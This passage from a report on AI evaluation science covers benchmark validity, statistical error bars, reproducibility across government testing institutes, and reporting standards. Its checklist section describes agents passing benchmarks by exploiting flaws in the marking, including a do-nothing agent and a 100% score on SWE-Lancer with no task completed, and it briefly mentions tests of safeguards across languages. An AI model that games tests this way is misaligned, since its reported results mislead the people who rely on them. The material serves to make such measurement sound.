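Kearns suspected that such a factor largely reflects size. Models with more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, tend to do better on most tests. But size is a design choice rather than an ability, and human test-takers have nothing comparable. Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 kinds of multiple-choice question from the BIG-Bench Hard collection. An ordinary factor model produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors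 explained. Larger models tended to score higher on it.

The thesis proposes a "structured capabilities model", which makes two changes. It lets size contribute to each ability:

f = w log n + u

where n is the number of parameters, w gives the effect of size on each ability, and u is the part of the ability that size does not explain. It also replaces each score x with a transformed score based on log[(x − c)/(1 − x)], where c is the score a model would get by guessing. Scores can then follow an S-shaped curve as ability grows, flat near guessing and again near 100%, instead of a straight line.

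With both changes, three sizeable factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variation. Kearns links the first to simple counting and parsing, the second to common sense and sarcasm, and the third to keeping track of many steps, and concludes that the general factor was an illusion created by size.

The results in the thesis support that conclusion less firmly than Kearns suggests. Kearns fitted another version with the S-shaped curve but without size, and it produced nearly the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%). The curve, rather than the allowance for size, therefore seems to have split the general factor. Kearns also named the factors after seeing the results. All the data came from multiple-choice questions in one collection, so a different collection might yield different abilities.

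Desai and colleagues used a related technique, item response theory, which works with individual answers instead of total scores. It assumes the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between a model's ability and the question's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid 20% of the answers and predicted them once with a single ability for both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separate abilities improved the predictions by only 0.011 for reasoning and knowledge, compared with 0.062 for refusal and over-refusal.

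A high score on a typical reasoning benchmark is therefore little evidence that a model reasons well, rather than that it knows a lot or is good at benchmarks. This does not prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing inside a model.

### Checklists

Unlike a factor model, which needs scores from dozens or thousands of AI models, a checklist needs only the benchmark and someone willing to read it closely. In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) at Stanford drew up 46 criteria after interviewing more than 20 policymakers, developers and researchers. The criteria range from design, such as whether the benchmark defines the ability it tests, to upkeep, such as whether users can report faults. At least two of the researchers scored each of 24 benchmarks, giving 0 to 15 points per criterion.

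Fourteen of the 24 benchmarks neither tested the same model more than once nor reported statistical significance or uncertainty. Seventeen had no easy-to-run script for reproducing their published results. MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, had the lowest average score, at 5.5 points, while the science test GPQA scored 11.0. Anthropic had reported results on both when it introduced its Claude 3 models, without mentioning the difference in quality.

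Reuel and colleagues say that their BetterBench checklist does not establish construct validity, which would take experts in each subject. A benchmark earns credit for defining an ability and explaining how its tasks relate to it, but a well-written, mistaken explanation could still earn full marks. A good score is evidence of careful work, which makes validity more likely but doesn't demonstrate it.

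Agent benchmarks need further checks because an agent acts in a simulated environment and can reach states that nobody planned for. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist built around two conditions. The first, task validity, requires that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. The second, outcome validity, requires that the marking reports success if and only if the agent has completed the task. SWE-bench Verified fails the second condition when its tests accept a faulty fix. The checklist also covers how benchmark builders report results.

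Of ten popular agent benchmarks, seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting. Zhu and colleagues did not stop at reading the documentation. They tested the flaws they suspected, and some of the results are startling:

- τ-bench includes airline requests that the agent ought to turn down, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent that returned nothing at all passed 38% of the airline tasks, and so beat an agent built on GPT-4o, which managed 35%.
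- An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without completing any of them.
- KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, overstated agents' success by 31 percentage points because its checks tried too narrow a range of inputs.

The group then used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and cut the overstatement of agents' scores there by 33 percentage points.

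Running an agent that does nothing is one of the most cost-effective ways to check a benchmark. It costs almost nothing, and if the agent passes, the benchmark is not measuring what its builders intended. However, this check catches only gross failures. It will not detect a benchmark that requires real work but tests the wrong skill.

### Whether one model is really better than another

Even on a valid test, a gap between two scores may be due to chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argues that researchers should treat evaluations as experiments and report how precise their results are. The method they use to calculate that precision can change their conclusion.

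Suppose two models answer the same 200 questions, and model A gets 62% right while model B gets 58%. The simplest approach treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions and adds up the uncertainty in each:

√(0.62 × 0.38/200 + 0.58 × 0.42/200) ≈ 0.049

The standard error of the difference is about 4.9 percentage points, larger than the 4-point gap itself, so by this calculation the result is almost no evidence of a real difference.

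But the models answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. That shared difficulty cancels out if one compares the models question by question:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 110 | 14 |
| **A wrong** | 6 | 70 |

On 180 of the questions the models did equally well or badly, so all the information about which is better comes from the other 20. Give each question a value of 1 if only A solved it, −1 if only B did, and 0 otherwise. The average is (14 − 6)/200, or 4 points, as before. Its standard error is

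√((20/200 − 0.04²)/200) ≈ 0.022

or about 2.2 points, less than half the earlier figure. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives z ≈ 1.8, just short of the 1.96 that researchers conventionally require.

The 95% range for the true difference runs from about −0.3 to +8.3 points. The evidence leans towards A but does not rule out equal ability, or even a very slight advantage for B. It also does not show that the models are equal, since A could be ahead by 8 points. An exact calculation is slightly more cautious, and finds that if neither model were better, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would occur about 12% of the time. A firmer answer would require more questions. If A's true lead were 4 points and the models disagreed as often as they did here, a test would need about 480 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

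Even researchers who know statistics well can overlook pairing. Kearns compared the structured capabilities model with an older method by having both predict scores on the same 19 kinds of question. The new model's average error was lower, at 1.16 against 1.47, but Kearns reported that the difference was not significant (p = 0.637). That p-value matches the result of a test that ignores the pairing. A paired test on the errors printed in the thesis gives p ≈ 0.18, which is still inconclusive. About 70% of the improvement comes from a single kind of question.

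A standard error also covers only some of the uncertainty. In the example above, it measures how much the score could vary by chance with the choice of questions. It does not account for prompt wording, leaked answers or differences between laboratories, and Ulurmak and Kurban note that such effects may be as large as the gaps between leading models. If questions come in groups, such as five about one passage, the true uncertainty is usually larger than the result of these formulas.

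### Whether validity research can keep up

A common objection to this work is that models change so fast that developers may have stopped using a test by the time anyone has shown it is valid. Bean and colleagues' 2025 review includes papers only up to 2024. Kearns used a leaderboard that its organisers had already closed because its benchmarks no longer tested what newer models could do. Some benchmarks have become too easy within months of release.

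Many of the faults are in the tests and don't change with each new model, which weakens the objection. Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis separately on 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released after it, and their findings held for both groups. The gym question in BBQ does not distinguish stereotyping from careless reasoning, whichever model answers it.

Much of the work is also quick. Before releasing a benchmark, its builder can write down a definition, run a do-nothing agent and calculate a paired standard error. Comparing a new benchmark with dozens of others used to take a lot of computing. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours on high-end chips, but they published their scores, so other researchers can now run some of the same models on a new benchmark and see which existing tests it resembles.

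The objection remains stronger for agents. To save computing, Desai and colleagues left out every task that takes more than one exchange, so their results do not cover the long tasks on which developers now test agents. Predictive validity takes time to establish because somebody has to wait and see how models perform in use. A test can also become less valid over time. Models do markedly worse on fresh problems in the style of GSM8K than on GSM8K itself, probably because they have seen the originals in training, so a score that once reflected arithmetic now partly reflects memory. Benchmark builders therefore need to repeat at least the easy checks as new models arrive.

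## Whether another laboratory gets the same result

In late 2024, government institutes in Singapore, Britain and the United States gave the same AI model the same school mathematics problems, the GSM8K set. Singapore's first score was 89.9%, Britain's was 94.8% and the United States' was 96.4%. Singapore could have repeated its own test many times without noticing a problem, because the settings that caused the gap would have stayed the same.

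Laboratories that test steel or drinking water have the same difficulty, and they have standard ways to measure it.

### Variation within and between laboratories

In *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), the first part of a standard known as ISO 5725, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) splits a test result into three parts:

y = m + B + e

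Here y is a single result and m is the average that all laboratories would get. B, which ISO calls the laboratory component of bias, is how far one laboratory's results tend to sit above or below that average. The last term, e, is the random error in a single run. Only e changes when a laboratory repeats its own test, so repeatability depends on e alone. Reproducibility depends on B as well, and the variances add up:

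reproducibility variance = between-laboratory variance + within-laboratory variance

Suppose three laboratories each run the same benchmark twice on the same model and get these percentages:

| Laboratory | First run | Second run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63 | 65 | 64 |
| B | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| C | 71 | 75 | 73 |

The pairs of runs have variances of 2, 2 and 8, which average 4, so the within-laboratory standard deviation is 2 points. The three laboratories' means have a variance of 27. Random error accounts for 2 of that, because each mean averages two runs (4 ÷ 2). The remaining 25 gives a between-laboratory standard deviation of 5 points. The combined standard deviation is √(25 + 4), or about 5.4 points.

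The difference between two results varies √2 times as much as either result does. Two runs in one laboratory should therefore differ by less than 1.96 × √2 × 2, or about 5.5 points, 95% of the time. For single runs in two different laboratories, the limit is 1.96 × √2 × 5.4, or about 15 points. If both laboratories averaged ten runs each, the limit would fall only to 14 points, because averaging reduces random error but not each laboratory's bias.

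A real study would need more than three laboratories and a written method that all of them follow. People who quote AI scores often name only the benchmark. Laboratories can also agree and still be wrong, for instance if they all use the same faulty answer key. ISO limits the standard to methods that give a single value on a continuous scale. This excludes a red team's written findings, but a benchmark percentage is close enough to qualify.

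### Proficiency tests and accreditation

An ISO 5725 study measures how well a method works across laboratories. Proficiency testing, which ISO covers in a separate standard, uses a similar arrangement to check the laboratories themselves. An organiser sends every participant the same sample, such as water containing a known amount of lead, and each reports a result without seeing anyone else's. The organiser then calculates a z-score:

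z = (x − X)/σ

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the value the organiser has assigned to the sample, and σ is the deviation the organiser considers acceptable. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory. At 3 or more in either direction the laboratory has to find out what went wrong, and anything in between is a warning. If the assigned value is 70 and the acceptable deviation is 4, a laboratory that reports 58 has a z-score of −3.

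Nobody knows the right score for an AI model on a benchmark, whereas whoever prepares a water sample for a lead test knows how much lead is in it. An organiser would therefore have to use the participants' average or a reference laboratory's result as the correct score, and either could be wrong. When the three institutes first compared their GSM8K scores, they could not tell from the numbers alone whether Singapore's was too low or the other two were too high.

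Accreditation covers more than proficiency testing. Under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, an accreditation body examines a laboratory's staff, equipment, records and impartiality, how it validates its methods, and how it calculates the uncertainty in its results. The body also considers how the laboratory performs in proficiency tests. Accreditation applies only to the tests on a published list, so a laboratory may be accredited to measure lead in water but not bacteria.

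Accreditation does not certify the product a laboratory tests, or guarantee that the test suits the conclusion someone wants to draw. An accredited laboratory could run GSM8K without error for a client who then advertised the score as proof of general reasoning ability.

### The joint tests by government institutes

The GSM8K comparison came from the first of three joint exercises by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the three institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download. They also ran SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. Its F1 score rewards correct answers and penalises unsupported ones.

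| Institute | GSM8K at first (%) | GSM8K after checking (%) | SQuAD2.0 (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| Britain | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |

All three had tested the model on GSM8K with eight worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. They exchanged code, read the model's answers together, and traced the gap in their scores to the limit on answer length and the code that picked out the final number. Correcting these cut the standard deviation of the three scores from 3.4 points to 0.9. The British institute had used different worked examples from the other two, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

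Britain and the United States published their GSM8K scores with margins of ±0.6 and ±0.5. These margins match the sampling error for the benchmark's 1,319 test questions, so they don't include differences between laboratories. Singapore's 6.3-point correction was about ten times as large as either margin.

The institutes deliberately varied their prompts on SQuAD2.0. The American team let the model reason before answering and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the others gave basic ones. The standard deviation of the scores was 4.7 points, close to that in the invented example above. Because the institutes were not following one method, this is not a failure of reproducibility in ISO's sense, but it does show that naming a benchmark leaves much of the test unspecified.

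The second exercise, which the network presented in February 2025, tested whether safeguards work in different languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore gave two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, translated prompts in ten languages, including Cantonese and Telugu. Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Mandarin prompts on their own systems. The main results come from one run per language, after repeat runs in a few languages had given consistent totals.

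Marking was itself a problem. Human markers and the language model used as an automatic marker disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. Human markers also disagreed with one another. The French and English versions of one answer, about how a rogue agent might disable copyright protection, had similar content, but only the French marker thought the answer detailed enough to act on. Canadian markers judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, under which the copyright in T. S. Eliot's work expired in 2016, so a prompt meant to test copyright abuse no longer did so.

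The exercise also had a cybersecurity part, which only Britain ran, while other members studied the records. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) found that agreeing on prompts and software in advance made the results much quicker to review than in the first exercise. Sharing a setup brings laboratories' scores closer together, but it also spreads mistakes. If all three institutes had started with Singapore's original GSM8K setup, they might have agreed on a mistaken score of about 90%.

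### Agents

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the third exercise, which tested AI agents. Singapore led one half, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Britain, Australia and the European Union's AI Office ran the other half, on cybersecurity (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025).

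The cybersecurity teams tested two openly available models on 119 hacking exercises from the Cybench and Intercode benchmarks, with ten attempts at each. The teams all started from the same settings, then each changed different ones. Seah and colleagues analysed the runs together instead of comparing scores between institutes, so the results are better evidence about how settings affect scores than about whether different laboratories get the same result.

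Most of the settings mattered less than the first exercise might lead one to expect. Rewording the agents' instructions had no significant effect, and neither did taking away one of their tools. Doubling the amount of text an agent could read and write produced almost no extra successes. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, did matter for one of the models, whose average score on Intercode fell by 39% between the lowest and highest settings. (The list of key findings at the end attributes the decline to the other model, contrary to the detailed results.)

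Repeating a task under identical conditions often gave a different result. One model solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, and the other model did the same on 39. Averaging the results removed much of this variation, and the uncertainty in the overall success rate stopped falling after about five attempts.

Averaging could not remove the effect of faults in the test computers. Error messages suggested such faults in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. All 20 attempts at one task failed, and the records show that an agent could not download a file that the researchers could open in an ordinary web browser. A laboratory with different network settings might have got a different score from the same model.

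In the half that Singapore led, automatic markers disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the language and the marking model. They often disagreed when an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, which people counted as a failure and the automatic marker as a pass. The English pass rate for one model also differs between chapters, at 57% in the Canadian team's and 60% in the French team's, apparently from the same runs. The teams may have treated unmarkable answers differently.

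### One model, several scores

Procedures can differ far more than they did in these exercises. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments that people can solve in full. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported two scores for the same model. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information a model works from during a long task.

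Both scores are correct. The 62.7%, which the foundation treats as the like-for-like figure, is the one needed to compare Astra with a rival's model, while the 99.9% is more informative about what Astra can do with its developer's tools. In ISO's terms these are two methods, and a laboratory that reports "an ARC-AGI-3 score" without naming the harness omits a choice that changed Astra's score by 37 points.

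The scoring rule can also change a result. Suppose an agent finishes 50 of 100 tasks properly and passes another 20 by exploiting a flaw in the marking code. Its success rate is 50% if the testers count those 20 as failures, 70% if they count them as successes and 62.5% if they leave them out. In June 2026 METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one under each of three scoring rules, and did not regard the figures as robust. (A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time.)

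### What developers have promised

Independent replication would be especially useful for tests of dangerous abilities, because developers run many of these tests themselves and decide what to release partly on the results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 50%, on whether outsiders would replicate the developer's tests of what its models can do, followed by OpenAI at 25%. Both companies reserved the right to decide whether this replication would happen.

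The results were similar for tests of safeguards. Anthropic scored 50% because it had promised to share its evaluation materials publicly, OpenAI scored 25%, and the other ten developers scored 10% or less. No developer scored above 25% for having outsiders vet or help design its capability tests.

Stelling and colleagues graded how fully each company's policy met a criterion, so Anthropic's score of 50% doesn't mean that outsiders repeated half of its tests. They also caution that a company's practice may differ from its policy. A developer could allow replication without having promised it, but outsiders can't plan on access that a developer may refuse. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but each company ran its own tests, so this was not replication.

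### What is hard to hold fixed

The organiser of a water test can fill 30 bottles from one tank so that each laboratory tests the same water. An AI tester can do nearly the same with a model whose weights, the numbers that define it, are public. But two laboratories may still run the model on different hardware, or one may store its weights less precisely than the other to save memory. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes lists both among the small differences that can affect a score.

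A laboratory tests a closed model by sending questions over the internet to a system that the developer controls. The developer may update the model, or withdraw it before anyone repeats the test. The developer may also add instructions or safety filters that the laboratory can't see, or change how long the model reasons before it answers.

Even careful testers can misread results when they don't know a model's settings. In the cybersecurity exercise, one model could choose from its full range of possible next words, while the other's settings ruled out unlikely ones. Seah and colleagues suspect that these limits explain why raising the temperature harmed only the first model. They could consider this explanation because they knew the settings. Someone testing a closed model might have concluded that the second model was simply more reliable.

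Private test questions create a different obstacle. Other laboratories can't rerun the full FrontierMath test, for instance, without help from Epoch AI. According to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute, members of the international network agree that evaluators should report enough for others to replicate their results, but haven't agreed on what to withhold. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's institute has since argued for openness about aims and methods but secrecy about dangerous material, such as questions on biological weapons. The owner of a secret test could let a few trusted laboratories run it. Everyone else would have to trust their results, but that is better than relying on one laboratory.

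Computing, time and staff limit what even governments can repeat. Ten attempts at each of 119 tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt, could use almost 3 billion tokens for one model at one setting. The cybersecurity teams tried only two alternative sets of instructions because the runs took so long. The fraud and leakage tests required less computing but more people, because native speakers had to read what each agent had done.

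### Is AI testing too immature for accredited laboratories?

The first argument against accreditation is that AI tests change quickly. An accreditation body needs a settled method to check a laboratory against, but a popular AI benchmark can be out of date within a year or two. AI testing has no equivalent of the water sample with a known amount of lead. The public might also mistake a laboratory's accreditation for approval of the models it tests, and an official-looking certificate would make weak evidence more persuasive than it should be.

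Under ISO/IEC 17025, laboratories can be accredited for new methods, including ones they developed themselves, provided they validate them. Accreditation covers particular tests rather than a whole field, and running a fixed benchmark on a downloadable model is narrow enough to count as such a test. Three institutes got within two points of one another on GSM8K once they had compared their code. An outside assessor could look for laboratory errors such as a limit on answer length that is too short, or code that misreads a correct answer.

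For agent tests, accreditation might assure readers that a laboratory keeps good records, but they would learn little from it about the score, because markers disagree on as many as four tasks in ten and the test computer may cause many of the failures. Red-teaming results are even harder to reproduce, because they depend on the ideas of whoever is attacking the model.

A more serious difficulty is that the tests on which laboratories can agree tend to be no longer informative. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes acknowledged that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably already too easy when it chose them. A regulator gains little from knowing that a laboratory can accurately run a test that every new model passes. Supporters of accreditation can reply that good habits carry over, so a team that checks for cut-off answers on an old benchmark will also check for them on a new one. That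 is plausible, but the joint exercises did not test it.

Proficiency testing could start without waiting for accreditation. An organiser could give 15 laboratories the same downloadable model, benchmark and written procedure, and collect every score before revealing any. In the first joint exercise, the institutes met every week and fixed their code together, so their final scores show only how closely laboratories can agree when they help one another. If the blind scores had a standard deviation of 5 points, a regulator could not sensibly base a rule on a 3-point difference between two laboratories' results. Repeating the exercise with a new agent benchmark would show whether the laboratories that did well on the old benchmark also do well on one they have never run.

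## How a research method becomes a standard

A blind comparison between laboratories needs a written procedure that all of them accept. Such a text becomes a standard once people agree on it. It may cover how to test a model, how to report the results or, as with the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, how independent an evaluator must be. Developers can also create a standard by copying one another, without writing anything down. Researchers can publish a reporting template, government institutes can issue guidance, and formal committees can negotiate a text. Copying is the fastest route and committee work the slowest, but a regulator writing a rule can cite a committee's text and has little to cite if the standard is only a habit.

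### Adoption by habit

SWE-bench Verified became a standard without a vote. Developers began quoting scores on it, and any developer that left it out made its model harder to compare with a rival's. The habit was hard to break. In February 2026, OpenAI advised developers to stop quoting the test, but *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), with data to March 2026, still pairs SWE-bench Verified scores with GPQA-Diamond scores for 34 models from 10 developers. Developers report most scores for leading models themselves, and independent checks follow weeks or months later.

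Developers may use a benchmark's name without following the same procedure. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, built the Virology Capabilities Test to see whether models can solve problems with laboratory protocols. In spring 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all reported results on some version of it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the three reports. OpenAI had asked its models to pick one correct answer to each question. SecureBio later published its recommended method, which requires a model to find every correct answer and is much harder.

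The choice of version changed whether OpenAI's o3 looked better at virology than its older o1. Both scored 59% on the easier version, but when SecureBio tested them using its own method, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. In their reports, Google gave uncertainty ranges but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no uncertainty ranges.

### Reporting templates

One remedy is to agree on what every report must contain. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up such a list for benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons. They reviewed known faults in developers' reports, consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and published a first version with sample answers, a three-page form and a scoring guide. They followed the example of medicine, where the CONSORT guidelines list what researchers should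 report about a clinical trial.

| STREAM category | What a report should give |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger in question, the results that would rule it in or out, and a sample question with an answer |
| Construction and marking | The number and type of questions, the origin of the marking rules, who or what marked the answers, and how well markers agreed |
| Drawing out ability | The exact model version, the safeguards switched on, and the prompts and tools |
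| Performance | Typical or best scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | Human scores and how the testers found those people, or another comparison and a reason for using it |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what would prove it wrong, a forecast, the time allowed for studying results before release, and any notable disagreement |

These categories contain 28 criteria. Some are alternatives, because a report needs different details depending on whether people or a model marked the answers. A report earns partial credit for meeting the minimum and full credit for doing more. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's confirmation instead.

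Reed and colleagues, who had all worked on STREAM, applied it to the three reports from spring 2025. Two of the reviewers scored most tests separately, all three reviewers settled the disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one laboratory test but only 8 of 22 for another. The Claude Opus 4 report did so for at most 11 of 23 criteria on any test, and the Gemini 2.5 Pro report for at most 5 of 19. No report included a sample question, gave full details of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or specified what would prove its conclusions wrong.

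All three reports came out before STREAM, so their scores do not show whether developers follow it. The scores are a baseline for measuring change, but they are probably higher than was typical, because Reed and colleagues chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time.

Missing details can hide an important result. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers of its report could learn that the model had improved but not that it was performing at an expert's level. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other studies and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and might have matched them on the rest. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the experts took the harder version of the virology test.

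McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to grade how an evaluation is reported, not the evaluation itself, so a developer can satisfy it with a full description of a bad test. STREAM also includes little about the people who ran the test. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) drew on 25 earlier papers to propose a template for reporting that context. They then scored 20 reports by developers and outside evaluators from 2023 to 2025, giving each item 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a thorough account.

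| Audit card item | Average score (out of 2) |
|---|---|
| Justification of the choices made | 1.10 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| Who the evaluators are | 0.75 |
| What they evaluated | 1.25 |
| How they evaluated it | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity (how evaluators were selected and paid) | 0.15 |
| Review | 1.10 |

Seventeen of the 20 reports gave no information on how evaluators were selected or paid. That matters less in a developer's own report, where readers can guess who paid, but reports by METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute also scored zero on this item. Scores could vary widely within one company, and the averages for Google DeepMind's four documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44. As with STREAM, the scores reward only openness, so a report can get full marks for review by admitting that nobody reviewed the work and explaining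 why.

Both templates depend on somebody filling in a form. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, tried to avoid this by building a database that fills itself from public records. Reuel had earlier led the work on the BetterBench checklist. The new group reviewed 52 papers and organised their recommendations into five stages, from the design of a test to its publication. The database covers the parts that public documents are likely to contain. It traces each score to a particular set of questions and scoring rule, and shows readers four things:

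- whether the record includes the settings needed to rerun the test, such as temperature and the limit on answer length;
- how many of 28 documentation fields have an entry;
- whether the developer or an outsider reported the score;
- whether scores from different reporters or test conditions disagree.

The database's first release, in June 2026, held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule. Where a developer and an outsider had both tested a model on the same benchmark, the outsiders supplied an average of 16.6% of the settings and the developers supplied none. But 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. In 94 of 181 sets of results from more than one organisation, the scores differed by more than the database's 5% threshold. Some of those differences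 may be due to chance, since the threshold doesn't account for sampling error.

The typical benchmark had entries for only 10.7% of the documentation fields. Reuel and colleagues attribute such gaps to public reporting in general, but their database probably explains some of them. They had matched descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so most of the others were bound to look poorly documented. Developers may also have reported settings in documents that the database did not capture.

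Writing a template is easier than getting people to use it. Reuel and colleagues compare theirs with 15 earlier tools and templates, and acknowledge that people have seldom adopted such documentation. *Frontier Lag* (2026) adds VERSIO-AI, a checklist for ordinary studies that test a named model on a practical task, and invites comments on it for 60 days. With so many templates available, a developer can pick one it already satisfies. CONSORT spread because medical journals asked authors to follow it, but no equivalent body decides whether a developer may publish a system card.

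### Guidance from government institutes

An institute can publish guidance under its own name. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, which draws on its work testing models with American developers. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, use or evaluate AI. The draft's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

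Anyone could comment on NIST's draft guidance for 60 days. *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), sent by civil rights and other civil society groups, welcomed the work and asked NIST to expand it. CAISI said it did not plan to publish the feedback, although public records requests might still lead to its release. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whose suggestions changed the text.

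Other governments used NIST's January draft before it was final. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide to best practice for third-party evaluators that relies on the draft more than on any other document. The guide also draws on academic research. It refers evaluators to a checklist for agent tests that Zhu and colleagues published a year earlier, and its advice on construct validity closely follows what Bean and colleagues recommended after reviewing 445 benchmarks. If institute staff read its paper, a research group can thus influence ten governments' advice in about a year without joining a committee.

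The guide covers only automated tests of ability that use existing benchmarks. It leaves out how to build a test and how to interpret the results, along with these kinds of evaluation:

- attempts to break a model's safeguards;
- tests of agents, although many of the same practices apply to them;
- assessments that need specialist judgement;
- tests of what a model tends to do;
- studies of how much a model helps people compared with existing tools;
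- open-world evaluations, a newer approach that the network describes as still emerging.

The network sensibly started with automated tests, because new evaluators will probably run those first. But the guide is of little use for finding out whether a coding agent deletes files without permission or whether a model would help a novice make a weapon.

NIST has since drafted a four-stage method for organisations to design evaluations around their own needs (NIST AI 200-2, August 2026), as ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes. A hospital could learn more from a test designed this way than from a general benchmark, but it would have trouble comparing its results with those of other organisations.

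### Formal committees

ISO writes its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), through a subcommittee called SC 42. Countries take part through national bodies, and the INCITS/AI committee represents the United States. In March 2025, NIST began a pilot project to bring more people into this process and speed it up. NIST would write a "zero draft" with public help, make it as complete as possible, and hand it to the committees.

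NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) describes how a draft can become a standard. NIST offered four topics and, after public input, chose two: testing, and the documentation of models and data. For each topic, it publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a full draft and collects comments again. It then submits the draft to INCITS/AI, which decides whether to propose it to SC 42. If SC 42 accepts the proposal, its members negotiate the text by consensus. NIST does not expect to maintain the document and will have no more say over it than any other contributor to a national body.

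The people who wrote the text therefore lose control of it, and early commenters have no guarantee that their contributions will be kept. The process has also been slow. The documentation draft reached public comment in July 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026). In August, 17 months after announcing the project, NIST still listed the testing draft as an outline.

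NIST's outline for the testing standard concentrates on definitions and on how an organisation should choose its approach. An appendix summarises current methods, but NIST does not intend the standard to prescribe particular ones because it thinks the field is changing too fast. The outline uses "evaluation" as the broad term and "testing" for evaluation that follows a strict, repeatable procedure. Verification checks a system against its specification, while validation checks it against its intended use. For example, a chatbot might pass verification because it does everything listed in a client's contract, but fail validation because it is no use to the client's customers.

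Agreed definitions would prevent some confusion, but they would not have closed the gap between the institutes' first GSM8K scores. Laboratories would still need a more detailed procedure for each test.

In Europe the corresponding committees belong to CEN and CENELEC, which write standards at the European Commission's request. These standards can carry more legal weight than ISO's. If the Commission accepts one as a "harmonised" standard under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. CEN also has a cooperation agreement with ISO, so either body can adopt the other's texts.

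### Who has a say

Researchers can join SC 42 only through national bodies, whose members include companies, government agencies, consultants and some academics. NIST describes the American committee as led by the private sector. Membership can involve fees, but for most academics the larger obstacle is time. A developer can pay a standards specialist to attend meetings for years, whereas a university lecturer who attends still has classes to teach and gets no publication from the work. Large employers can spare staff more easily than small research groups can, so the committees may lean towards industry even if nobody intends to exclude academics.

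The zero drafts make it easier to contribute early. NIST accepts marked-up copies, lists of concerns and letters by email, and lets organisations hold sessions for spoken comments. Once the text reaches the committee, however, commenting by email does not give anyone a vote.

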